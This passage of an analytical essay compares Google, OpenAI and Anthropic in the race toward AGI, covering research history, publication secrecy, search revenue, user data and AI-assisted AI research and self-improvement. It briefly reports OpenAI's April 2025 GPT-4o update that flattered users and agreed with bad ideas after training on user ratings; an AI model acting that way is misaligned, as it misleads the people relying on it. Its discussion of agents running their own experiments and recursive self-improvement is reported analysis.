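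AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of building blocks, is DeepMind's most celebrated result and probably the least relevant to AGI. At an international contest in 2020, its median score was 92.4 out of 100, close to the accuracy of laboratory measurement. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. AlphaFold uses the attention mechanism, which came from language research, but little of the work on AlphaFold has been used in language models.

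Two less famous results from 2022 contributed more to general systems. Researchers at Google Brain, the company's in-house AI team, found that a large model solves harder problems if its prompt contains worked examples that show each step. Such examples raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model on a set of school mathematics problems from 18% to 57%. DeepMind's Chinchilla paper showed that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. A model with 70 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers, beat DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher after training with the same compute on more than four times as much text.

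### OpenAI

OpenAI used Google's transformer to test how much a model could learn from a single training task. Its first GPT model (2018) learned to predict the next word in thousands of books and then needed only brief extra training for each job. GPT-2 (2019) had 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-3 (2020) had 175 billion. GPT-3 could often do a new task after seeing a few examples in its prompt, without further training. That made it the first widely known model that a company could offer for almost any task involving text.

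*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gave OpenAI a reason to spend so much on size. Its researchers measured a model's loss, which is lower when the model predicts text better, and found that it fell smoothly as compute (C) rose:

loss ∝ C^(−0.05)

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" reported that loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.05, so ten times the compute lowers it by about 11%. This small gain held over many orders of magnitude, so a company could estimate the result of a very expensive run from a series of cheap ones. Chinchilla later corrected the paper's advice on how to divide compute between model size and data, but it confirmed that loss falls predictably as compute grows.

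A model that predicts text well does not necessarily follow instructions. Researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind had worked together in 2017 on training systems from human preferences, and OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3 in three steps in its InstructGPT work (2022):

1. People wrote good answers to sample requests, and the model learned to imitate them.
2. People ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and a second model learned to predict their rankings.
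3. Reinforcement learning adjusted the first model to produce answers that the second model scored highly.

Human evaluators preferred the outputs of a fine-tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. OpenAI used nearly the same training method for ChatGPT.

OpenAI's next large contribution came in September 2024 with o1, the first widely available reasoning model. It solved 74% of the problems in a difficult American school mathematics competition with one attempt at each, while OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12%.

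In September 2026, OpenAI used about 10,000 AI agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. Live Science reported that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accuses OpenAI of taking up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. In November, OpenAI released a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4, according to Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. DeepMind had been working on faster matrix multiplication for years with specialised systems, including AlphaEvolve. These proofs are stronger evidence about general intelligence than AlphaGo's victories, because mathematical research has no fixed list of moves.

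### Anthropic

Anthropic's published record is shorter, partly because several of its founders did their best-known earlier work at OpenAI. Jared Kaplan (first author of the scaling laws paper), Tom Brown (first author of the GPT-3 paper) and Dario Amodei (who worked on both) helped found Anthropic in 2021. A company can therefore lose some of the expertise behind its published research, as OpenAI did when many of the people who knew how to do this work left.

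Anthropic's main published training method is Constitutional AI (2022). A model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a written list of principles, then learns from the revisions. Next, a model compares pairs of answers using the same principles, and its choices replace many of the human rankings in OpenAI's method. This makes feedback much cheaper and lets the developer change the model's behaviour by editing the principles.

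Anthropic has also contributed much to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. A single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to understand. Anthropic's researchers trained a second network to split the activity of many units into separate patterns, most of which respond to one recognisable idea. In 2024 they extracted millions of these patterns from Claude 3 Sonnet. When they strengthened the pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model mentioned the bridge in nearly every conversation. This work helps researchers check what a model has learned, but there is little public evidence that it makes models more capable.

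Anthropic said in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it generally does not publish research that makes models more capable, because it does not want to speed up the field. Its public research record therefore doesn't show how it took the lead in 2026. General systems drew about equally on published work from Google and OpenAI up to 2022, and more on OpenAI's after that. They drew much less on Anthropic's, yet its Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest recorded score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the number of discoveries a company has published is a poor guide to whether it has the best model.

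### How ideas reach rivals

An AI company can use a rival's idea almost as soon as it reads about it. Most experiments fail, and a company that reads about a success avoids paying for the failures. If one idea in 20 works and each costs $1 million to test, the company that finds the working idea spends about $20 million, while a rival that reads the paper spends $1 million. The table shows, for some of these results, how long rivals took to announce work that built on them or was similar.

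| Result | First announced | Early work by a rival | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Google, June 2017 | OpenAI's first GPT, June 2018 | 12 months |
| Very large general language model | OpenAI's GPT-3, May 2020 | DeepMind's Gopher, December 2021 | 19 months |
| Better balance of size and data | DeepMind's Chinchilla, March 2022 | Meta's Llama, February 2023 | 11 months |
| Training from AI feedback | Anthropic, December 2022 | Google's experiments, September 2023 | 9 months |
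| Reasoning model | OpenAI's o1, September 2024 | Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, December 2024 | 3 months |

The gaps are approximate, since companies often finish a model months before they announce it. But the shortest gap followed the result with the least published detail. OpenAI said that o1 learned through reinforcement learning but did not explain how, and Google announced a reasoning model within about three months. DeepSeek followed a month later and published its method. Rivals may already have been working on the same idea, and once OpenAI had shown that it worked, they also knew it was worth spending more on.

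Companies published their research because the best researchers came from universities and wanted credit for their work. That began to change after ChatGPT's release. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 in March 2023 left out the model's size, design, data and training compute, and cited the "competitive landscape" as well as safety. The Washington Post reported that spring that Jeff Dean, then Google's head of AI, had told staff that Google would share papers only after it had used the work in products. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had added stricter internal reviews and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI.

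Secrecy makes a discovery more valuable to the company that made it, so future discoveries may give a more lasting lead than the transformer gave Google. Delaying a paper by six months matters in a race where the lead has changed every few weeks. But publication rules can't stop researchers from changing employers, and several of Google's most senior researchers left in 2026.

### Why Google did not release a chatbot first

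Google had a capable chatbot well before ChatGPT. In January 2020 its researchers described Meena, which produced replies that were both sensible and specific 79% of the time, compared with 86% for people. Its successor, LaMDA, which Google announced in May 2021, had up to 137 billion parameters. According to the LaMDA paper of January 2022, making the model larger improved the quality of its conversation but did much less for safety and factual accuracy. Google's researchers therefore trained it further on people's ratings and taught it to look up facts with a search tool.

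Two of the engineers behind these chatbots, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, wanted the public to use them. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that executives had turned down several of their requests, saying the chatbot did not meet Google's standards for safety and fairness. Both left in 2021 to found a chatbot company, Character.AI. In August 2022 Google began letting small groups of Americans try LaMDA in a few restricted demonstrations.

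OpenAI released ChatGPT that November as a free "research preview". It reached a million users in five days, which surprised many of OpenAI's staff. The New York Times reported in December that Google's management had declared a "code red". According to CNBC, Dean said at a staff meeting that month that Google had to move more conservatively than a small start-up because mistakes would do more harm to its reputation.

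Investors soon gave Dean's argument some support. Google announced its chatbot, Bard, in February 2023, and an advertisement showed it getting a fact about a space telescope wrong. Alphabet's shares fell nearly 8% in a day (Silverio, 2026, *How Is AI Really Impacting Google?*). ChatGPT often made similar mistakes, but few people had relied on OpenAI for facts.

Anthropic's history is the best evidence that fear of losing search income was not the only reason to wait. Anthropic had no older business to protect, yet after training the first version of Claude by the spring of 2022, it chose to use the model for safety research instead of releasing it, according to *Core Views on AI Safety*. Google, whose finances were very different, also held back a chatbot that year, and both companies gave safety as a reason. Google may still have worried about search as well.

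### The merger of Google Brain and DeepMind

Google also had two large AI research groups, Google Brain in California and DeepMind in London, each with its own leaders and software. Both were training very large language models in 2021 and 2022, Brain with PaLM and DeepMind with Gopher and Chinchilla. This split Google's chips and skilled people across several models, while OpenAI would have put them into one.

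Pichai combined the two groups as Google DeepMind on 20 April 2023. Hassabis became head of the new unit and Dean became chief scientist, reporting to Pichai. Pichai wrote that one team backed by Google's computing resources would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI". The unit's first major project was Gemini, which Google released in December 2023.

The merger removed an obvious source of waste, but Google then took almost two years to top the Epoch Capabilities Index. Part of that delay was unavoidable, since the researchers had to agree on common tools and then train several generations of models. The merger came less than five months after ChatGPT appeared, which suggests Google could have done it earlier if its leaders had felt the same pressure.

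### Theories of why incumbents hold back

The economist Kenneth Arrow described the replacement effect in 1962. If an incumbent earns 10 from its existing product and would earn 12 from a replacement, it gains only 2 by inventing the replacement, while a newcomer would gain 12, so the newcomer should spend more on the invention.

Richard Gilbert and David Newbery replied in 1982 that Arrow had compared the wrong outcomes, because someone else may invent the product if the incumbent does not. Suppose entry would leave the incumbent with 4 and the newcomer with 5. The incumbent then stands to lose 12 − 4 = 8 if the newcomer invents the product first, while the newcomer stands to gain only 5, so the incumbent should invest more. The result holds whenever a monopolist would earn more than the two competitors combined, as it would here (12 versus 4 + 5).

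The two arguments rest on different assumptions about how likely a rival is to enter. Let p be the incumbent's estimate of the chance that a rival enters if it does nothing. By waiting, the incumbent expects to earn 10(1 − p) + 4p, or 10 − 6p. If launching first would secure the full 12, it gains 2 + 6p by launching rather than waiting. This gain is Arrow's 2 when p is 0 and Gilbert and Newbery's 8 when p is 1. In 2021, no chatbot had been a great commercial success, so Google had little reason to think p was high, but after November 2022 a rival had entered and p was 1.

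Gilbert and Newbery, however, were writing about patents, which let an incumbent keep a newcomer out by inventing first. Google could not have kept OpenAI out by releasing LaMDA. If launching first would have left Google with 6 instead of 4 once OpenAI entered, it would have gained 2, no more than in Arrow's case, even if it had been certain that a rival was coming. Jennifer Reinganum also objected in 1983 that when nobody knows how long an invention will take, the incumbent is in less of a hurry because it keeps earning from its old product in the meantime.

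Clayton Christensen's *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997) suggests another explanation for the delay. Established firms listen to their best customers and neglect products that are worse by those customers' standards, even when such products improve quickly. The disk drive maker Seagate, for example, built prototypes of a smaller drive in 1985 and shelved them after its existing customers showed little interest. LaMDA resembles those prototypes because it was less accurate than a page of search results and had no place for advertisements. The theory fits less well on price, because Christensen's newcomers usually sell something cheaper, while a chatbot's answer cost far more to produce than a list of links.

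Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark found a different obstacle in their 1990 study of companies making equipment for printing circuits onto chips. Established firms often failed when the parts of a product stayed much the same but fitted together in a new way, because their departments and habits matched the old arrangement. Google had the language model, the index of the web and the advertisers, but separate teams managed each, and search was built around a list of links. This theory explains the merger better than Arrow's does, since combining two laboratories does not reduce a company's fear of losing search income.

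### What AI answers have done to search revenue

Google has since added the technology to search. AI Overviews, written summaries above the usual links, reached all American users in May 2024. AI Mode, which lets people converse with the search engine, followed a year later. The replacement effect implies that these features should cost Google money by displacing searches that earn more, but Gilbert and Newbery's argument implies that Google should add them anyway, because those searches would otherwise go to ChatGPT.

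Google has said that AI increases the number of searches. Pichai told investors in late 2025 that search was in an "expansionary moment", according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Q3 Report*. Growth in search revenue supported this for more than a year. It reached 17% in the fourth quarter of 2025, according to Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*, and 19% in the following quarter. In the *Q1 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) said that AI features were bringing people back to search more often.

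| Quarter | Search revenue growth on a year earlier | Google's AI features at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 10% | AI Overviews widely available, AI Mode in testing |
| Q2 2025 | 12% | AI Mode opens to all American users |
| Q3 2025 | 15% | AI Mode has 75 million daily users |
| Q4 2025 | 17% | AI Mode expands worldwide |
| Q1 2026 | 19% | AI Overviews and AI Mode in wide use |
| Q2 2026 | 17% | AI Mode passes 1 billion monthly users |
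| Q3 2026 | 12% | Fastest growth in searches for five years |

The third quarter of 2026 provides the first good evidence of displacement. Searches grew faster than at any time in five years, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), yet revenue growth slowed sharply. Google told investors that one cause was "the lower monetization we were seeing in AI Mode", meaning that a search in AI Mode earns less than an ordinary one (Rijo, 2026, *Google AI Mode gains local retailer ads after Search growth slows*).

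Rijo found in Alphabet's quarterly report that clicks on advertisements rose 8% in the quarter and the average price per click rose 4%, which together account for the 12% growth in revenue (1.08 × 1.04 ≈ 1.12). Over the first nine months, clicks rose 11% and the price also rose 4%, so the whole slowdown came from clicks. Searches were growing faster while clicks were growing more slowly, so the growth rate of ad clicks per search must have fallen. The click figures also include Gmail, Maps and Google's app store, but they are the best measure Alphabet publishes.

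Revenue can grow more slowly than searches when some searches move to AI Mode and earn less there. Suppose searches grow 20% in a year and a tenth of them move to AI Mode, where each earns 30% as much. Revenue then grows about 12%, since 1.2 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3) ≈ 1.12. These numbers are invented, because Google publishes neither the growth in searches nor what an AI Mode search earns. The football World Cup may also explain part of the difference, since few advertisers pay to appear beside a match score. The tournament ran until 19 July, and Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, said that search use reached a record during it.

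The loss is modest so far. Google's search revenue was $63.35 billion, while analysts had expected about $65 billion, according to trend.at's *Alphabet verfehlt Umsatzerwartungen deutlich* (2026). If growth had stayed at 17%, revenue would have been about $2.8 billion higher. It still rose by nearly $7 billion from a year before.

Some reporting makes the damage look larger. Landymore (2026), in *Google’s Embrace of AI Is Backfiring Spectacularly*, relays The New York Times' finding that search advertising brought in less than half of Alphabet's revenue for the first time. This happened because Google Cloud's revenue doubled. If it had grown by 12%, as search did, search would have made up about 56% of Alphabet's revenue, close to its share a year earlier. Landymore also cites a marketer who cut one client's monthly search ad spending from $2,000 to $500. The average price of a click rose,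 however, so other advertisers have evidently kept bidding.

Google would probably have lost more by doing nothing. *ChatGPT reaches a fifth of Google search volume as Taboola blames AI* (Rijo, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT now handles a fifth as many search-like requests as Google. OpenAI benefits from a high number and chooses what counts as search-like. But Silverio also concludes that AI has made the search market larger, reduced Google's share of it and made each search harder to earn money from. An AI Mode search that earns 30% of the usual amount is still worth more to Google than one that goes to ChatGPT. In *Here's why Alphabet stock plummeted today* (Marketplace, 2026), Chirag Shah of the University of Washington said that Google was cannibalising its own product but had to, "because if they don't, somebody else will".

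Google has behaved as Gilbert and Newbery would predict. It made AI answers more prominent while they were earning less, and it has responded to the slowdown by adding ads to them. Rijo describes screenshots from November 2026 in which sponsored products appear beneath an AI Mode answer about golf shoes, and more sponsored shops appear in the product panel that the answer opens. One user reported in October that the AI Mode button had disappeared from the search bar, but Rijo (2026), in *Is AI Mode doomed?*, found no sign of a wider retreat. Google extended ads in AI Mode to ten more countries that same week.

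The replacement effect could still influence Google through its shareholders. On 29 October, Alphabet's shares had their largest fall since the company listed in 2004, which wiped out about $482 billion of market value. In *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading* (Huamani, 2026), fund manager David Wagner said that investors worried about AI needed to see search "accelerating, not decelerating". Tom Davenport of Babson College told Marketplace that the market had overreacted, because Google has usually found ways to earn money from new features. Google has also cut the cost of producing an AI Mode answer to its lowest level since launch. But if advertising in AI Mode does not catch up, Google's managers will have to defend both lower search income and record spending on data centres to the same investors. Anthropic and OpenAI also have to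 justify their spending, but neither has a search business that shareholders expect it to protect.

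## Users, data and AI-assisted research as sources of advantage

Google's search business supplies data as well as money. The fourth premise of the case for the incumbents is that their users and data improve their models, through a loop Corrigan describes in which better products attract larger audiences and larger audiences help improve the products. AI labs also have a newer loop that needs few outside users, in which they use their best model to help research the next one.

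### What the companies learn from their users

Corrigan's loop works well in search. If many people who type the same query skip two results and click on the third, Google can use those clicks to rank the third one higher. A small search engine gets too few rare queries to do the same for them. In the US government's competition case against Google, Judge Amit Mehta found in August 2024 that Google collects as much user data in 13 months as Microsoft's Bing does in more than 17 years.

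Clicks are less useful for training a language model, which learns mainly from text that people wrote for other purposes. YouTube is probably more useful. CNBC reported in June 2025 that Google trains its models on part of YouTube's library of about 20 billion videos. Video might help with visual perception, where the models of late 2026 make most of their simple mistakes. But Google has not been able to stop competitors from using this data. According to The New York Times, OpenAI transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos to train GPT-4.

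Android mainly gives Google distribution, since it puts Gemini on billions of phones. Google counted more than 750 million monthly users of the Gemini app at the end of 2025, a number that has since reached about a billion. ChatGPT already had a larger audience in late 2025, so Google has no clear advantage in chatbot users.

OpenAI and Anthropic also learn from coding agents, which write and run programs for their users. A lab learns much more about what its model can and cannot do from a long programming job than from a request for a recipe. According to OpenAI, more than 70% of the users of Codex, its coding agent, gave it a task in May 2026 that would take a person over an hour. Anthropic has fewer consumers and puts much of its effort into programming and professional work, according to DeepTech深科技's *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* (2026).

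### Which interactions can train a model

Reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt, and most interactions don't produce a reliable one.

| Interaction | What the company can observe | Value for training a general model |
|---|---|---|
| An agent changes a program | Whether the tests pass and the programmer keeps the change | High, if the tests cover what the user wanted |
| A tool suggests the next line of code | Whether the programmer accepts it | Good, but only for short steps |
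| A chatbot answers a question | A rating, a follow-up question or silence | Mixed, because users often can't tell whether the answer is right |
| Someone searches the web | Which result the person clicks on | Low, though very useful for ranking pages |
| Someone watches a video | How long the person watches | Low, though very useful for recommendations |

Cursor, which makes programming software, has shown how quickly a company can use feedback from users to improve a model when that feedback is clear. In September 2025 it described training its code-completion model on whether programmers accepted the model's suggestions, using more than 400 million requests a day. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

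Training a chatbot on users' ratings of its answers can make it worse. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that had been trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people and agreed with bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company concluded that the ratings had weakened the main training signal that kept flattery in check. More ratings of the same kind would not have fixed this, because users sometimes prefer wrong answers.

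A lab can also get the best kind of training signal without any users. It can take a public program, remove a feature, and ask the model to rebuild it until the original tests pass. It can run that exercise thousands of times, whereas a customer's request usually comes once and often without tests. The lab still needs users to show it which tasks are worth practising.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now runs Google DeepMind, argued on the company's podcast that a model that solves very hard mathematics but can't book a restaurant is not general enough, and that products reveal problems researchers would not have thought of. DeepTech深科技 adds that having many users and products doesn't guarantee better feedback, because picking out the useful signals is itself a technical problem.

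### Contracts, privacy rules and court orders

Much of the most useful data belongs to business customers, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google promise not to train on it by default. Businesses provide most of Anthropic's revenue, so by default Anthropic can't train on the work of the programmers who use Claude most. Since August 2025, it has asked users with personal accounts whether it may train on their conversations and coding sessions. OpenAI and Google train on consumers' chats unless the user changes a setting.

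Google also holds a lot of data that it does not use. It said in November 2025 that it does not train Gemini on people's Gmail messages. In the European Union, the Digital Markets Act bars it from combining personal data from services such as Search and YouTube without the user's consent.

In September 2025 Judge Mehta ordered Google to give qualified competitors some of its search index and some data on how people use search. He also banned exclusive contracts for distributing Search or the Gemini app. Google appealed in January 2026. Google had earlier refused OpenAI's request for access to its search results, and the order could help a company like OpenAI build a better search tool for its chatbot. But the data sharing covers only search, so rivals don't get YouTube's videos or people's conversations with Gemini.

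### Selling AI and reaching AGI

Users give a company a clear advantage in selling AI, even if its model isn't the best. Google can put Gemini in front of people who have never chosen a chatbot, and a business that already keeps its documents with Google has a reason to buy Google's AI as well.

The evidence that users help a company build the best model is much weaker. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT had any users, and GPT-4 then held the longest lead on record. Since then, Google has had more users and data than any other company, but it has led the Epoch Capabilities Index only briefly. Anthropic took the lead in 2026 with far fewer users.

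Free users also take up chips that could otherwise run experiments, so popularity can slow research. Users help most when they pay enough to cover the chips they use and fund some research too. Businesses that use coding agents are more likely to do this than people who use a free app.

Having a very large number of users could still matter near the end of the race. Legg's test for minimal AGI is a search for ordinary tasks the system fails at, and a billion users will find such tasks faster than any team of testers. This would help Google fix the last everyday weaknesses of a model already close to AGI, but it does not help much in getting a model to that point.

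### What AI now does in AI research

The second loop runs inside the lab. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September account of how its staff work, divides AI research into six stages using a scheme from Epoch AI. The table pairs these stages with evidence from that account, from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* and from later OpenAI figures in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

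| Stage | Who does the work in 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Decide what to work on | People | High-level planning is a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents write |
| Design ideas and experiments | People, with growing help | Claude can often suggest a better next step when a researcher has gone off course |
| Build code and datasets | Mostly AI at Anthropic | Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged in May 2026, but OpenAI's agents succeed at only 25% of jobs writing inference code |
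| Run and monitor training | Increasingly AI | OpenAI's agents succeed at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs |
| Analyse results | Shared | OpenAI researchers ask colleagues for technical help less often |
| Communicate findings | Shared | OpenAI's use of agents grew in this stage, as in all the others |

Success at single stages does not make an agent an automated researcher. If an agent did each of the six stages correctly 79% of the time, with independent errors, it would complete the whole loop without a mistake only about 24% of the time (0.79^6).

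### AlphaEvolve

The best-documented early example of AI improving its own development comes from an incumbent. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system that searches for better computer programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares its method to natural selection:

1. A person supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which is a second program that scores any solution.
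2. AlphaEvolve puts some of the best programs found so far into a prompt.
3. Gemini models propose changes to them. A fast model tries many ideas and a stronger one makes fewer, better suggestions.
4. The evaluator runs the new programs and scores them.
5. AlphaEvolve stores the results and uses the best ones in the next round.

One of its programs schedules work in Google's data centres and recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. That figure covers all of Google's computing, not just AI. But if the same share applied to the AI chips Google was running at the end of 2025, the saving would equal about 24,000 H100s.

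AlphaEvolve also sped up an important piece of matrix multiplication code in Gemini, known as a kernel, by 23%, which cut the model's training time by 1%. The overall saving was small probably because the kernel took up only about a twentieth of training time, in which case even eliminating that time would have shortened training by only about 5%. The parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole, a principle computer scientists call Amdahl's law.

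The method needs a good evaluator, so it works much better for chip design and scheduling than for choosing a research direction. It also isn't exclusive to Google, because Google Cloud now sells AlphaEvolve to outside customers. One of them, the payments company Klarna, used it to double the training speed of its models.

### Code, experiments and judgement at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic can attribute more than 80% of the lines merged into its main codebase to Claude, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Its leaders have put the share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain because it measures the number of lines and not their value. Human review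 of the code has also become a new bottleneck.

Claude's most impressive results come when someone else has set the goal. In one test, Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns that these speedups depend on how inefficient the starting code is and do not carry over to real training runs.

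Another experiment gave Claude agents the open problem of how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% of the gap in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring method. The agents' solution also did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

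The ability to choose what to try next is harder to measure. Anthropic found 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, gave various models the work up to that point and had them suggest a next step. A second model, which was shown how the session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the human's 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments at which the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. The models can therefore catch mistakes, but replacing all of a good researcher's decisions with theirs would make the work worse.

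The November instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), as reported by EconoTimes, estimates how often agents finish real research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, and for tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over. The success rate would rise even without better models if researchers had learned to pick tasks that agents do well, but the figures would understate the improvement if they had started handing over more ambitious tasks.

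OpenAI has handed more work to agents. By mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. The median researcher's daily use was worth over $600 at list prices in August and $2,400 in October. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, though, Udinmwen (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that "humans are still central to AI development".

OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their agents. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its staff. Taken literally, this means a team with agents and 70 chips does as well as a team with 100 chips and no agents, so having agents is equivalent to having about 43% more compute. That is nearly as large as the gap in available compute between OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2025. The question was hypothetical, and researchers may misjudge how they would work without a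 tool they use every day.

### How much faster research is going

Lines of code and completed tasks matter here only if they lead to better models sooner. The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

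METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The estimate uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR thinks AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it.

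Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR received no payment from Anthropic and was free to publish its main conclusions, so its assessment deserves more weight than a company's own account. In a separate report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that Anthropic's July models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

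Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why doubling the speed of progress requires much more than doubling the speed of researchers. Models improve through better algorithms and more training compute, so if compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour, so labour must become four to nine times (2² to 3²) as productive. Cotra raises this to about ten, because faster researchers also use up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12.

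### Whether a lead compounds

Suppose one lab is three months ahead of another. If both move at the same speed, the follower stays three months behind. If the follower moves 25% faster, it makes 15 months of progress in 12 months and catches up. If the leader moves 25% faster instead, its lead doubles over those 12 months to six months of progress at the follower's speed.

A constant lag in time can still mean a growing gap in ability if progress speeds up. According to Epoch AI, the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a lab three months behind the leader trails by about 3.5 points. If both labs double their speed, the same three-month lag becomes a gap of about seven points.

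For a lead to compound, being ahead has to make the leader faster. A simple model has two opposing forces. Let g be the lead in months, a the extra speed the leader gains from better AI for each month of lead, and c the extra speed the follower gains from copying. Then:

rate of change of g = (a − c) × g

The lead grows if a is larger than c and shrinks if it is smaller. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot experiment, gives a very rough idea of a. It randomly assigned people to work with Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6, a model about four months older, and gave them eight hours to speed up a training script. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours, which is 1.8 times as fast.

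Suppose half of a researcher's work is of this kind. By Amdahl's law, the researcher becomes 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/1.8), or 1.29, times as fast. On Cotra's assumption about labour and compute, algorithms then improve √1.29, or 1.13, times as fast. A four-month lead therefore adds about 13% to the leader's speed, or roughly 3% for each month of lead. If the follower could copy nothing, a three-month lead would grow to 4.3 months in a year and take almost two years to double. If copying also reduced the lead by 5% a month, the net effect would be to shrink it to about 2.4 months in a year.

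This balance could change as AI does more of the research. If AI did all the research labour with the same 1.8-fold advantage, a would rise to about 8.5% a month, and the lead would grow even with copying at 5%. People still did most of the research for much of the period since 2024, so the frequent changes of lead in that time are only weak evidence about the next few years.

### The case for diminishing returns

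The leader runs out of easy ideas first and has to work on harder ones. Suppose a model that is twice as efficient does twice as much research, and this research produces r further doublings of efficiency. If r is 0.7, the first doubling leads to 0.7 more, then 0.49, and so on. The total, including the first, approaches 3.3 doublings, so the gain from this source levels off at about tenfold. If r is above 1, each round is larger than the one before. Nobody has measured r well for frontier models.

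Public records of algorithmic progress partly support the sceptics. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), a METR note from August, followed seven long-running efforts to make algorithms more efficient and found no clear acceleration in any of them. In a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, competitors had cut the time about 700-fold since 2019, and AI had made five credited contributions, a fairly small part of the total. One of the seven records changed dramatically in October, when OpenAI's system found a much faster method of matrix multiplication. Labs may also keep their best discoveries secret, according to the note.

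Compute may limit AI-assisted research before a shortage of ideas does. An agent can propose 100 experiments in an afternoon, but the lab still needs chips to run them. Kavukcuoglu says agents already control part of the compute for Gemini research and use it to run their own experiments. He hasn't yet seen them make a leap as large as the invention of the transformer, and he doesn't know whether self-improvement will keep accelerating or slow down. METR, however, has so far seen no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says a naive extrapolation from METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but he allows that the estimates could be wrong.

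### What a permanent lead would require

A lead could become permanent only if returns to AI-assisted research stayed high and the leader kept the benefits to itself. The second condition conflicts with selling the model, because rivals' researchers can then use it too. Anthropic has tried to deal with this by limiting how much Claude Fable 5 helps with the development of frontier models, including pretraining systems and chip design. A leader could go further and delay releasing its best model, but it would lose revenue that pays for its compute.

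The leader would also need enough chips to test what its agents propose. An incumbent with slightly weaker models might keep up by running more experiments. This is the best chance for Google's hardware to help it in AI-assisted research, but Google would have to give those chips to DeepMind instead of renting them out.

Finally, for AI-assisted research to give a lab an advantage, its rivals would have to gain less from theirs. OpenAI already uses more agent labour than human labour, and Kavukcuoglu credits self-improvement with Gemini's recovery in autumn 2026. If he is right, a lab that had fallen behind used AI-assisted research to catch up. But a lab could reach AGI first without a permanent lead, since a three-month lead would be enough if it lasted until then.

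## How Google lost and regained its place at the frontier, 2025 to 2026

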